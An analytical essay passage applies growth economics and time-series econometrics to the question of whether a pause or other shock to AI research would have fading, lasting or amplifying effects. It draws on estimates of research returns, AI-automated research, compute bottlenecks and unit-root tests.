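Here B corresponds to s. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), estimates B at 0.55, so an economy one percent larger tends to grow about 0.55 percent faster.

Roodman then used the fitted model to simulate alternative histories. Twenty economies began with the same output as the real one and followed the same equation, differing only in their random shocks. Output exploded by 3000 BC in one simulation but still had not by AD 5000 in others. Shocks moved the take-off by thousands of years partly because early growth was slow. An economy that grows 0.1 percent a year needs about a century to recover from a 10 percent loss, while one that grows 5 percent a year needs about two years. With positive feedback and no outside growth, the slow-growing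 economy never makes up that century. If s were negative and outside inputs kept growing, each shock would fade and the simulated histories would stay close to one path.

Roodman's model fits history fairly well. Real output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. But when Roodman fits the model only to data from before 1820, output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of its predictions, so the industrial revolution was faster than earlier history would suggest. Since 1990, growth has been slower than predicted.

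The results also depend on very old and uncertain data. Nearly every simulated economy that starts in 10,000 BC eventually explodes. When Roodman extends the data back a million years and starts the simulations there, 98 percent never explode. The model shows how chance can have lasting effects under positive feedback, but we can't reliably use it to estimate how much chance mattered in human history.

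### Shocks that change the destination

The shocks discussed so far change when AI reaches a given capability, or how capable it is at a given date. Under path dependence, a shock can also change where a system ends up. Small shocks may fade completely while large ones have permanent effects, so experience with small shocks can be misleading about large ones.

In the inflation model from *A continuum of path-dependent equilibrium solutions induced by sticky expectations* (Krejčí, Kwame and colleagues, 2017), people keep expecting the same inflation rate as long as actual inflation stays within a certain distance of it. Once the distance becomes too large, their expectations follow actual inflation just far enough to stay within the limit. After a small shock, the economy returns to where it was. A larger shock shifts expectations, and the economy settles at a different inflation rate, where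 it stays after the shock ends. With some settings, a large enough shock causes runaway inflation.

Technologies can have thresholds of this kind if people forget some of what they know. When knowledge is scarce, forgetting can outpace discovery, but above some level of knowledge, discovery is faster. In one of Roodman's simulations without random shocks, two economies start with the same population, but the second has 0.3 percent less technology, capital and skills. The first eventually explodes and the second declines into a poverty trap. Losing half a percent at the start would have made the first economy decline too, while the same loss after take-off would only have delayed its growth.

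Path dependence can also decide which of several technologies wins. W. Brian Arthur's 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, models two technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, and two kinds of customer, each with a different favourite. Customers arrive in random order. At first they all choose their favourites, and the lead changes by chance. If a run of luck puts one technology far enough ahead, its larger following outweighs personal preference, and all customers choose it from then on. The winner may be the technology that would have been worse in the long run. Before lock-in, later customers can cancel a lucky run, but after lock-in an equally long run has no effect because customers no longer choose by personal preference.

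Research can also lock in to one technology. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hemous model researchers who choose between clean and dirty technologies. If the two are close substitutes, the more advanced one has the larger market, so research on it is more profitable and its lead grows. When dirty technology is ahead, a temporary subsidy for clean research can reverse this, because researchers will keep choosing clean technology once it is far enough ahead. If the government ends the subsidy too early, research goes back to dirty technology. Delaying the subsidy makes the switch harder, because the dirty lead keeps growing.

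The same logic could apply to a halt in AI. If a ban on large training runs lasted a few months, labs would probably wait and then return to their old methods. If it lasted several years, they might develop methods that need less computation, along with the chips, software and expertise to support them. The field could keep using those methods after the ban ended. Its overall rate of progress might be higher or lower than before, and the single number A would not capture the change in direction.

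### Can feedback stay positive?

The standard objection to models with positive s is that they predict infinite output. Roodman quotes Solow's complaint that saying a quantity will eventually exceed any bound is quite different from saying it will do so "before Christmas". Nothing physical becomes infinite, so s must eventually fall to zero or below. The effect of shocks depends on whether this happens soon, and why.

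One possible reason is a bottleneck. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth depends on tasks that are essential but hard to improve, and that these tasks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates research. Suppose a research project spends half its time on writing code and half on waiting for experiments. Making the coding ten times faster makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. As AI gets better at coding, each further improvement adds less to research. In the equation, μ falls towards zero and s becomes negative unless β is zero or less.

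This argument requires at least one essential task that AI can't speed up much. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, quotes a result by Charles Jones for the opposite case: if machines do all the work in both production and research, the model reaches infinite knowledge and income in finite time. Rinehart rejects that prediction because businesses adopt new technology slowly. Electricity, for example, took about 50 years to replace steam power. Slow adoption weakens the feedback through revenue, but it is a weaker objection to feedback through automated research, because AI companies can use their own models as soon as those models work.

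The fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself rule out a positive s either. In an example by Roodman, the economy can produce more of everything except natural resources, which account for a tenth of production. One percent better technology then eventually raises output by 10 percent, so s is positive if β is below 10. Roodman estimates that β is about 4, applying his definition of research input to US data. But the example assumes that more output leads to more people, which is no longer true in rich countries. If AI could do the work of people, the economy could once again produce more workers by investing, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another acceleration.

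Temporary feedback can also amplify a shock. In the accelerating example, with s = 0.5 and no outside input growth, suppose that a bottleneck reduces s to zero once A is ten times its starting level. Without a halt, AI reaches that level after about two and a half years and then grows at a constant rate of 1.74 a year. With a one-year halt at the start, it gets there a year later, and from then on the logarithmic gap between the two paths stays at 1.74, up from 0.64 when the halt ended. The AI without the halt is then 5.7 times as advanced as the one with it, up from 1.9 times. The gap would start to close only if s became negative, and the delay would shrink only if research inputs also grew from outside.

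## Which of these models does AI research resemble?

Published estimates put AI research close to the border between shocks that fade and shocks that grow, and they fall on both sides of it. As long as ideas get harder to find, net feedback s = λμ − β is positive when

μ × (λ/β) > 1

The return to research, λ/β, is the long-run percentage gain in A for each 1% increase in research input. If the return is 1, research input must double for A to double, so s is positive only if doubling A more than doubles research input.

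Researchers usually estimate the ratio rather than β or λ alone. When progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research input, both of which can be measured at least roughly. This method can't separate λ from β, which makes it hard to estimate how fast a shock fades, because the half-life depends on λ alone.

### How quickly AI ideas get harder to find

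*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compares growth with research effort across the US economy and in several industries. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) uses its data to put the return to research at 0.32 for the whole economy and 5 for computer chips. Research input therefore has to rise almost ninefold to double the economy's productivity, but only by 15 percent to double chip performance.

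Software lies between the two. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied the chess program Stockfish, among other software. Davidson and Houlden (2025) and Ho and Whitfill (2025) later made estimates for AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects these figures and adds one based mainly on the cost of running models rather than training them.

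| Field | Return to research (λ/β) | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | – | Bloom and colleagues |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
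| Computer chips | 5 | – | Bloom and colleagues |

AI ideas thus seem to get harder to find much more slowly than ideas in the economy as a whole. But most of the ranges include 1, and even these ranges may be too narrow, because researchers disagree about both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio.

One disagreement is about how fast algorithms improve. Tadepalli pools four estimates, the most relevant of which tracks the price of running a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test. Excluding the effect of better chips, efficiency rose 3.2-fold a year. Staff at the leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the return would be 1.4 (the ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors). The lowest of the four estimates would give a return of 0.1.

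That low figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who retrained older AI designs with and without individual innovations. They account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contribute a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at any scale contribute a factor of only 2.6. If this is right, much of what looks like progress in algorithms depends on growth in compute and would slow if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that labs may have found ideas that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute. In that case, they would look for different ideas if compute stopped growing.

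Researchers also disagree about what counts as research input. Tadepalli counts only staff, while Cunningham and colleagues also count experiment compute and AI labour, weighting each input by its share of research spending. Suppose staff account for a third of that spending and grow 2.4-fold a year, while compute accounts for the rest and grows fourfold. Research input then grows faster than staff alone, and Tadepalli's return of 1.07 falls to about 0.76. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input both triple each year, which gives a return of exactly 1.

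### From revenue to compute

Better AI can attract money that pays for more research. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

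These figures don't measure how much AI progress contributed to the growth in compute. Chips deliver about 30 percent more computation per dollar each year, and most of that improvement would probably continue during a one-year halt to AI research. Cheaper computation accounts for about 19 percent of the fourfold annual growth, measured in logarithms, and higher spending accounts for the other 81 percent. Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the labs' money comes from investors rather than customers. That money is part of the feedback only if investors provide it because AI keeps improving.

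When input and progress both grow at steady rates, μ × (λ/β) equals the share of input growth caused by AI's own success. If we treat compute as the only research input, the product could therefore be as high as 0.81 if all the extra spending depended on AI progress, or close to zero if none did. It can't exceed 1 during steady growth, because s would then be positive and progress would accelerate.

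The same uncertainty affects estimates of how long a shock lasts. With λ = 0.6, the half-life of a small shock is about ten months if all the growth in compute comes from outside, and 4.4 years if only the improvement in chips does. Both would be 40 percent shorter with λ = 1.

The money loop may also weaken within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could still grow by taking a larger share. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80 percent of the world's total within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. For it to keep quadrupling each year, the AI industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI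 dramatically speeds up economic growth.

### AI that does AI research

The second source of feedback is AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how useful each new model would have to be for this loop to sustain itself. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. If the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 6.5 points also raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15 percent per point.

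They estimate that the actual gain has been at most 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent. Studies at that time had not shown that AI made engineers more productive, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which corresponds to μ = 0.56.

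Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains ranging from 1.4-fold to twofold, and a twofold gain would make μ only 0.28. Even if the figure for individual productivity were accurate, research as a whole would speed up by less, because it also needs compute.

On the other hand, the average over 16 points hides any recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the gain would be 17 percent per point, above the threshold. Some evidence suggests a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that runs AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Staff wouldn't use that much more compute for coding unless they found it valuable, though the growth may have started from a very small share.

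Spending offers another way to estimate the same quantity. Older data on the trade-off between better models and more computation suggest that one ECI point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 percent more AI workers of the old quality. If AI workers account for a tenth of research spending, one point raises research effort by only 1.5 to 3 percent. For one point to raise it by 15 percent, AI labour would have to make up at least half of research spending. Labs don't publish that share. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that labs track how much of their research spending goes to capital rather than staff, and how they divide up their compute.

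### Several weak loops can add up to a strong one

A research field can have diminishing returns and still be part of an accelerating system. Better software lets the same chips do more AI work, including chip design. Better chips then run more AI workers, which improve software. Davidson and colleagues modeled these spillovers and developed the approach further in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026).

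Their model has separate idea production functions for software, chip quality and general technology. The amount of AI labour is the quality of software multiplied by the number and quality of chips, and AI does some fraction of the human tasks in each field. Economic output pays for more chips and other capital. Growth becomes explosive, reaching infinity in finite time, if

0.5 × f(general research) + f(production) + f(software research) + 5 × f(chip research) > 1

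Here f is the fraction of tasks that AI does in each activity. The multipliers for the three kinds of research come mostly from their returns, so chip research, where ideas have only slowly become harder to find, has the largest. The multiplier of 1 for software is a round number between 0.83, the result for chess, and roughly 1.3, which Davidson and colleagues take from Erdil and colleagues for other software.

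Fully automating software research alone therefore puts the total close to the threshold for explosive progress. The total is 0.83 with the chess figure, so progress eventually slows, but 1.3 with the figure for other software, so progress explodes. If AI also does a tenth of chip research, the total rises by 0.5, which is enough for progress to explode even with the chess figure. Automating just over 20 percent of chip research would be enough by itself, as would automating about 14 percent of the tasks in all four activities.

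These thresholds are surprisingly low, partly because in the model, unlimited AI labour on some tasks can raise output without limit, even if people still do the rest at their old speed. The condition also concerns only eventual behaviour, and an acceleration through hardware could start slowly because factories take years to build and new chips take years to design. Finally, the high return for chips comes from decades in which engineers kept making transistors smaller, which they can't do forever.

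### Why more AI labour may not be enough

If AI labour became plentiful, experiment compute could become the bottleneck. How serious this would be depends on how well labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the two work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. When σ is above 1, enough of either input can make up for a shortage of the other.

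Suppose a lab starts with one unit of labour and one of compute, which matter equally and together produce one unit of research. AI then multiplies the labour while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Research with 10 times the labour | Research with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At σ = 0.5, even infinite labour only doubles research, so μ from AI labour falls towards zero.

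*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between compute and labour from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. The more easily a lab can replace people with compute, the more it should shift towards compute when its relative price falls. The estimate, from 27 yearly observations, is σ = 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are good substitutes.

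The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute, so a lab with ten times the chips may be able to run no more experiments than before. In this version σ is about zero.

If σ is above 1 and AI can fully replace human researchers, progress accelerates with fixed compute whenever λ is greater than β, and many of the estimates for software meet that condition. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates with fixed compute only if β is negative, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

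We can't tell from the data which of these versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if it stayed constant, but any change over time could badly distort the second result. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 R&D compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, so the assumed ratio was probably far off for at least one lab. The bottleneck may also not be absolute, because better researchers can choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, and AI might come to do this better than people.

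Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues more broadly that bottlenecks limit research progress. (He is not the Charles Jones of the semi-endogenous growth model.) Suppose machines account for a third of research spending and σ is 0.5. Making the machines infinitely productive at the tasks they already do would speed up progress only 2.25-fold. If AI could do only half of those tasks, and equipment such as microscopes did the rest, the speedup would be 1.44-fold.

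A one-time speed-up of this kind has a level effect in the semi-endogenous model. With λn = 0.55, as in the earlier AI example, making research 2.25 times as fast would put AI about a year and a half ahead of its old path.

AI could speed up research far more by taking over human tasks as well. With infinitely productive machines, the limit rises from 2.25-fold to fourfold if they take over a quarter of those tasks, and to 225-fold if they take over nine tenths. Benjamin Jones supports a σ of about 0.5 with an earlier study of hundreds of fields, although that study examined how researchers' contributions combine with each other, not with those of machines. He also points out that computers made statistical calculations vastly faster without a similar jump in economists' understanding. He expects larger gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics or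 software design, than in fields that rely on experiments. AI research has features of both because much of it is programming, but its results often depend on costly training runs.

### How the verdict flips

The table below shows the products of three of the returns to research and three values of μ from AI labour. The calculation leaves out money and assumes that experiment compute does not become a bottleneck. If a product is above 1, s is positive.

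| Return to research | Research effort doubled over 16 ECI points (μ = 0.28) | Quadrupled over 16 points (μ = 0.56) | Quadrupled over the last 8 points (μ = 1.13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (chess) | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 1.0 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 1.89 (language models) | 0.53 | 1.06 | 2.13 |

Six of the nine combinations give a negative s, including the one closest to Cunningham and colleagues' own calculation. But that one assumes a fourfold gain in productivity, which is probably too high, and spreads it evenly over the period, which probably understates the current effect. Money could also raise s. With a return of 1 and μ = 0.56 from AI labour, another 0.44 from revenue and investment would bring s to zero, though companies would need time to turn that money into working data centres.

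Tadepalli tests the uncertainty more systematically, in a model where the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. In this model, AI progress accelerates without limit only if AI takes over more research tasks and does more work per chip, both at a fast enough rate. Otherwise the tasks left to humans would limit progress, or the same AI labour would be spread over more tasks.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Automation is fast enough in 85 percent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. But the test tasks are tidier than real research, so this estimate may be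 too optimistic.

Work per chip improves fast enough in only 56 percent of the simulations, and both conditions hold in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The result is very sensitive to how quickly the compute needed to run AI falls. At the central estimates, lowering the return on efficiency by 6 percent is enough to prevent an explosion. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurs in 85 percent of the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 percent.

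Uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2 percent, even though Tadepalli assumes values below 1 throughout. In this model AI gradually takes over the tasks that hold research back, so a bottleneck doesn't have to last. But the model leaves out experiment compute, which AI labour can't take over as it does tasks. If each advance needs a fixed amount of this compute, as in Whitfill and Wu's version with σ near zero, cheaper AI labour would not make s positive, however fast efficiency improves. Whether better researchers can get by with fewer large experiments may therefore matter even more than how fast AI gets cheaper to run.

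## Can trend data tell lasting shocks from passing ones?

Estimates of how research works don't settle whether shocks to the rate of AI progress last or fade. Another approach is to set aside the mechanism and look at data on past progress.

Statisticians put the question in one equation. Let the gap be the distance between a series and its trend line, on a logarithmic scale. Then

gap this year = ρ × gap last year + new shock

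If ρ (rho) is below 1, each gap shrinks and shocks are transient. In the earlier AI example with a half-life of 1.3 years, ρ is about 0.58, so a gap of 10 percent falls to 5.8 percent after one year and 0.6 percent after five. If ρ is exactly 1, the whole gap carries over, which is a level effect. The series is then a random walk with drift. Each year it grows by its average rate plus a shock that is never reversed. Statisticians call this a unit root. If ρ is above 1, gaps widen and shocks are amplifying. A growth effect corresponds to a unit root in the growth rate.

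Fading and lasting shocks look alike at first. Suppose a typical shock is 2 percent a year. After three years, a random walk, in which shocks last, is typically 3.5 percent away from its original trend line, while a series with ρ = 0.58, in which shocks fade, is typically 2.4 percent away. After 25 years, the typical distances are 10 percent and about 2.4 percent.

### The argument over American output

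For a long time, most economists treated recessions as temporary departures from a steady trend. *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series* (Nelson and Plosser, 1982) tested 14 annual US series, such as output and prices, covering 60 to 120 years. For most of the series, it could not reject a unit root, which would mean that shocks have lasting effects. That is weaker than showing that shocks last, because a test can also fail to reject a unit root when it has too little data.

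Campbell and Mankiw (1987), in *Are Output Fluctuations Transitory?*, asked how much a surprise should change a long-range forecast. They did not subtract a trend line first, as was usual, because doing so makes lasting shocks look temporary. The line is fitted to whatever path a random walk took, so the walk seems to keep returning to it. With 100 quarterly observations of a random walk, the typical estimate of ρ, the share of a shock that carries over to the next quarter, is 0.91 after detrending. At that rate only 2 percent of a shock would remain after ten years, but in a random walk all of it remains.

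Campbell and Mankiw fitted 16 models to quarterly US output from 1947 to 1985. In most of them, when output came in 1 percent below expectations, the long-run forecast fell by 1.3 to 1.9 percent, because bad quarters tended to lead to more bad quarters. In three models shocks eventually disappeared, but 40 to 60 percent of a shock still remained after five years.

The answer depended on the period studied. In the better-fitting models of annual data from 1869 to 1984, only about 15 percent of a shock remained in the long run. Campbell and Mankiw distrusted this result because it depended on questionable output figures from before 1929. In *On the Existence and Interpretation of the "Unit Root" in U.S. GNP* (1988), DeLong and Summers used revised figures for the preceding century and still rejected the random walk.

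Cochrane (1988), in *How Big is the Random Walk in GNP?*, measured persistence more directly. In a random walk, ten years of independent shocks add up, so the variance of ten-year changes is ten times that of one-year changes. If shocks fade, the variance stops growing as the interval gets longer. The ten-year variance divided by ten times the one-year variance is therefore 1 for a random walk and less than 1 if shocks partly reverse. If they reverse completely, this ratio approaches zero over longer intervals.

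By this measure, US output showed little long-term persistence. Cochrane attributes the disagreement to simple models, which are fitted to predict the next quarter and can miss a slow reversal over many years. But *International Evidence on the Size of the Random Walk in Output* (1990) found that long-run growth was this stable only in the United States. *International Evidence on the Persistence of Economic Fluctuations* (Campbell and Mankiw, 1988) found that shocks had large lasting effects in six of seven rich countries.

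A few unusual events can also mislead the tests. Suppose a series returns to its trend within a year after every ordinary shock, but the trend itself once dropped by 20 percent. A single straight line fitted to the series will stay above or below the data for decades at a time, and whoever fitted it may conclude that all shocks last. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that even unlimited data would not correct this mistake. When Perron allowed the level of the trend to change in 1929 and, for postwar output, its slope to change in 1973, the tests rejected a unit root for 11 of Nelson and Plosser's 14 series. In this reading, only the crash and the oil shock had lasting effects.

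Zivot and Andrews objected that Perron had treated these break dates as if they were chosen independently of the data. Economists chose them because they knew what had happened, and someone who searches a random walk for a break will usually find one that looks convincing. Zivot and Andrews therefore estimated the break date from the data, a method that requires stronger evidence to reject a unit root.

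The debate did not settle whether shocks to output last. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series: A Re-examination*, concluded that the rival models imply very different persistence but that the tests can't tell them apart. Cochrane (1991), in *A critique of the application of unit root tests*, explained why no test can fully solve the problem. Adding a random walk with tiny steps to any series whose shocks fade produces a series with a unit root, but no test can reliably distinguish the new series from the old one using a sample of limited length.

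For AI policy, how much of a shock remains after two or five years matters far more than whether it ever fades completely. Data can provide at least some evidence about how much remains over those periods.

### Why growth effects are easier to rule out

The same data provide much more evidence about growth rates. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of US output per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The forecast was only about 5 percent too high, despite a depression and a world war in between. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and 1.75 percent after it. When growth was unusually fast or slow in one year, only about a quarter of the deviation carried over into the next, and a test firmly rejected a unit root in the growth rate.

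Jones used this stability to test theories of growth. If more of some input permanently raises growth, as some theories predict, and growth has not risen, then either the input has not risen or something else has offset it. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan's rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to more than 400,000 in 1987. Over these decades, productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan.

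This contradicts the idea production function with β = 0 that Romer, Grossman and Helpman, and Aghion and Howitt used in their early models. With λ = 1, a fivefold rise in research should have made growth five times as fast. Jones also rejected "AK" models, in which returns to investment in machines and skills never diminish. In several countries, investment in equipment rose from just over 4 percent of GDP to more than 7 percent without a lasting rise in growth. Jones estimated that a permanent rise in investment affects growth for at most eight to ten years. The evidence doesn't rule out Solow's model or semi-endogenous growth, where β is above zero.

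The test is less precise than the famous straight line suggests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in US growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88, which is wide enough to include a doubling of growth. The case against β = 0 is strong only because research rose so much. Neither transient shocks nor level effects change long-run growth, so the test can't distinguish between them.

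Aghion, Howitt and others replied with a new generation of Schumpeterian models, named after Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as a process in which new products displace old ones. In these models, a larger economy has more products to improve, so research is spread more thinly:

growth rate of A = θ (R/Q)^λ

Here Q is the number of products. If R and Q both rise fivefold, growth stays the same, so the rise in research no longer counts against the theory. Ideas for each product don't get harder to find, so a temporary halt still causes a permanent loss. A lasting rise in the share of resources devoted to research would still raise growth permanently.

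Tests on whole economies have often favoured the Schumpeterian version. In 2007, Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt pointed out that growth in the research workforce had slowed since the 1950s without a matching slowdown in productivity, which counts against semi-endogenous growth. The slow adjustment described earlier weakens this objection, because productivity growth could take decades to respond. Evidence on single products favours the semi-endogenous version. Bloom and colleagues found that research on computer chips and several other products had to grow many times over to sustain progress, and spreading research over more products can't explain that. Single products are the better comparison for AI, because the leading labs concentrate their research on a few models.

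### Shocks to single technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 improving technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. They modelled each cost, in logarithms, as a random walk in which part of a shock repeats the following year:

change in cost = average change + this year's shock + c × last year's shock

They then estimated each technology's cost trend at past dates, using only the five yearly changes before each date, and forecast its cost up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

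A random walk with c = 0 predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. With c = 0.63, the model matched the errors at almost every horizon. Taken literally, that model implies that a 1 percent surprise changes the cost by 1.63 percent permanently. Estimating c separately for each technology gave a lower average of about 0.27. Part of the correlation may be an artifact of averaging, because many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a pure random walk over each year produces a c of about 0.27.

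The good fit is consistent with permanent shocks but does not prove them. Five years are too few to learn a trend well, so at a horizon of 20 years about 80 percent of the expected squared error of a plain random walk comes from misjudging the slope. Large errors would therefore occur even if shocks faded. Applying the same forecasting rule to fading shocks, and ignoring corrections for small samples, gives the following expected errors:

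| How long shocks last | Squared error after 20 years (random walk = 100) |
|---|---|
| Forever | 100 |
| Half-life of 10 years | 94 |
| Half-life of 1.3 years | 47 |

The actual forecast errors were about twice those of the plain random walk, which is evidence against shocks having a half-life as short as 1.3 years for the typical technology. A half-life of ten years would be almost impossible to detect. Farmer and Lafond describe most of their series as much too short for unit root tests, and claim only that their forecasts are consistent with a unit root and beat several alternatives.

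The most important difference between these technologies and AI is how fast research grew. Few makers of chemicals or household appliances ever expanded research 2.5-fold a year, as in the AI example, so the semi-endogenous model also predicts that shocks to their costs will persist.

Patents show a similar difference between levels and growth rates. Pichler and colleagues note that the number of patents in a field is persistent from year to year, while changes in that number are not.

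### How much AI data a test would need

Suppose AI really follows the example with λn = 0.55, where a small shock loses half its effect in 1.3 years. From one month to the next, ρ is e^(−0.55/12), or about 0.955. The standard unit root test, by Dickey and Fuller, asks whether an estimate of ρ lies far enough below 1. One form of it uses the statistic

number of observations × (estimated ρ − 1)

With 36 monthly observations and an estimate that is exactly right, the statistic is 36 × (0.955 − 1), or −1.6. To reject a unit root at the usual 5 percent level, it must fall below a critical value. Fuller's tables give these values for a series that varies around a constant level and for one that varies around a rising trend:

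| Number of observations | Constant level | Rising trend |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −12.5 | −17.9 |
| 36 (interpolated) | −13.0 | −19.1 |
| 50 | −13.3 | −19.8 |
| 100 | −13.7 | −20.7 |

Because AI capability has a rising trend, the statistic would have to reach about −19 to reject a unit root. Estimates of ρ tend to be too low, which moves the statistic toward that threshold, but the same bias affects series whose shocks last. With 100 observations of a random walk, the typical estimate of ρ is 0.91, which gives a statistic of −9. A true difference of 1.6 is hard to detect against a bias that large, so the test would detect the fading shocks only slightly more often than 5 percent of the time, the rate at which it rejects a unit root by accident.

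Collecting data more often doesn't help, because the statistic depends on how many half-lives the data cover. Weekly observations would raise the count from 36 to 156, but ρ would rise to 0.989 and the statistic would still be −1.6. With λ and n unchanged, it would take about 40 years of data for the true ρ alone to bring the statistic to the critical value for a rising trend. The bias would shorten this somewhat, but it would still take decades. With a half-life of 4.4 years, the upper estimate in the previous section, it would take more than a century.

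Older AI data lengthen the record but add little information. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, assembled measures of AI progress that go back decades, including papers, patents and chess ratings. The "AI winters", when funding and interest fell, do not stand out as exceptions to their model. But their data have only one point per decade before 2000, so a six-year downturn could fall between two points. They also call several decades of correlated annual observations a small sample.

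### Records, ceilings and scales

The calculation assumed 36 clean monthly measurements, and real AI data are worse. If a better model comes out every three months, 36 monthly values of the best score contain only 12 new results and 24 repeats.

The best score so far can also never fall, so a setback shows up only as a longer wait for the next record. If one model gets a lucky score, the record may stay flat for months until a later model beats it. On a chart, this looks like a real breakthrough whose effect faded.

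Measurement error has a similar effect. An error in one model's score doesn't fully carry over to the next model's score, so some apparent shocks fade because they were only measurement errors.

Individual benchmarks have a ceiling, which makes lasting gaps seem to close. Suppose one lab stays one unit of capability behind another, and scores follow the S-curve used for the ECI with α = 1. When the leader scores 50 percent on a test, the follower scores 27 percent. Later, when the leader scores 98 percent, the follower scores 95 percent. The gap in scores has shrunk from 23 points to 3, although the gap in capability has not changed. The ECI reduces this problem by adding harder tests.

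The choice of scale can also make passing shocks seem to last. If progress follows a curve on the chosen scale but an analyst fits a straight line, the data will stay on one side of the line for years at a time. An unrecognised change in slope has the same effect, as Perron found for economic output. This matters for AI because Epoch AI's curves suggest that the trend changed in 2024.

### What would settle the question faster

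A second data series can help tell lasting shocks from passing ones when a single series is not enough. Cochrane used consumption this way for US output in *Univariate vs Multivariate Forecasts of GNP Growth and Stock Returns*. Households that expect a fall in income to pass have little reason to cut their spending. When output changed but consumption did not, the change in output was almost entirely temporary. In *Predictable Recoveries*, Cai, Den Haan and Pinder likewise found that the components of US output often predict a recovery that output alone does not.

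Research input could play a similar role for AI, because the semi-endogenous model predicts full catch-up only if inputs are still on schedule. Outsiders could check this only if labs published figures on compute and AI labour.

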